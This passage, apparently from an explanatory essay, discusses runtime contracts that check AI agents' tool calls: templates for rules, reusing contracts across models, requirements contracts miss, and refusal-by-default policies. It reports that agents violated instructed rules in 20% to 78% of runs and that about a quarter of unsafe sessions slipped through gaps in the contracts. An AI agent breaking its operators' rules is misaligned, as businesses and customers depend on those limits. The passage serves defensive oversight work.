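Reviewed templates address the problem earlier. An expert writes the pattern "always, if the tool is [X], then the amount is at most [N]" once, and nobody who uses it can forget the "always". Clear operator names also matter: Greenman and colleagues found that students misread an operator named "after", and their data suggest that renaming it "next_state" helped. In the survey of benchmarks, an ordinary comparison would be enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, so a still simpler precaution is to avoid temporal logic wherever a comparison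 will do.

Showing reviewers one session that the rule allows and one that it forbids, next to the rule itself, could help with the remaining errors. Siu and colleagues recommend such examples. They also suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, which would counter the habit of approving whatever they are shown. They have not yet tested either idea.

### Reusing and auditing contracts

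A company can keep its contracts when it replaces the model, as Xiao and colleagues did in their tests, because contracts refer to tool calls and measurements and not to the inside of the AI component. This reuse helps justify the effort of all this checking. Contracts also help an auditor, because the shell reports which rule failed and repeating the check gives the same verdict. A judge based on a language model is less reliable at both.

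Safety engineers have pursued reuse for longer, and their experience has been discouraging. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate consider software parts that come with contracts and safety evidence, so that a manufacturer can build them into several vehicles. Such reuse could save money because producing the evidence for certification costs far more than writing the software.

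Graydon and Bate give the example of a program that estimates how much fuel a heavy truck has left. The program can't hurt anyone on its own, but a wrong estimate may mislead the driver, who may then run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power. The developers of a reusable fuel estimator don't know which vehicle it will be used in, so Graydon and Bate conclude that its contracts are guesses about what might be required.

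The list of assumptions has a similar weakness, because no proof can show that a formal model leaves out nothing important, and people cannot reliably list everything their software depends on. Unrecorded assumptions have already caused accidents. Graydon and Bate therefore reject the idea that a part is safe to use whenever its stated assumptions hold. Each new system needs its own safety analysis, and the old evidence counts only if the old requirement covers the new one, the recorded assumptions hold, and nothing in the new setting undermines the evidence. Even identical source code needs new tests when compiled for a different processor.

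The refund contract would have the same problem on a small scale. Its limit of 42 assumes that every amount is in dollars. A second shop that copied the contract but traded in Kuwaiti dinars, each worth more than three dollars, would approve refunds worth more than three times the intended limit. The formula and the automaton would both be correct, and the first shop's reviewers would have had no reason to write down the currency.

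### The requirements that stay outside

The most serious objection to contracts is that they cover what is easy to check, while the worst harms may lie elsewhere. The benchmarks offer some support for this objection. Their unenforceable requirements include a ban on invented information and a ban on medical opinions from an assistant that handles patients' records. Violating either could do more harm than issuing an excessive refund.

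Omissions from contracts also seem to cause more failures than faulty checks do. Gaps in ContrAgent's contracts let through about a quarter of the unsafe sessions recorded from SOPBench, and errors in reading the traces explained almost none of these misses. When Xiao and colleagues gave the checker perfect information for its most influential predicate, whether the final action had succeeded, the share of unsafe sessions it caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%.

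Hong and colleagues reply that the easy requirements are still worth enforcing because agents often break them. When the rules were only in the instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs contained a violation that ordinary code could have prevented. This is a good reason to write the contracts, but it does not answer the objection. The experiment counted only violations of enforceable rules, so the shell's perfect score follows from how they measured it, and the other requirements remain untested.

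Sometimes changing the system makes a requirement easy enough to state as a contract. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to collect the customer's details before the details of the trip, but a shell cannot easily detect from a free conversation which of the two is happening. Hong and colleagues suggest giving the stages to separate agents and starting the second only when the first has finished, so that the software fixes the order. For the remaining requirements, they recommend that the company first decide which are critical and then use a judge based on a language model.

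FORGE lets a company specify what happens when no rule allows or forbids an action. If the default is to allow the action, a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed until it harms someone. Under a default of refusal, a forgotten permission shows up as a false block, usually within days, and the company can add the missing rule. Refusal by default suits payments, deletions and changes to a patient's record, where the useful actions are few enough to list. It does not suit the agent's messages to customers, because nobody can list in advance every sentence an honest and helpful agent might write.
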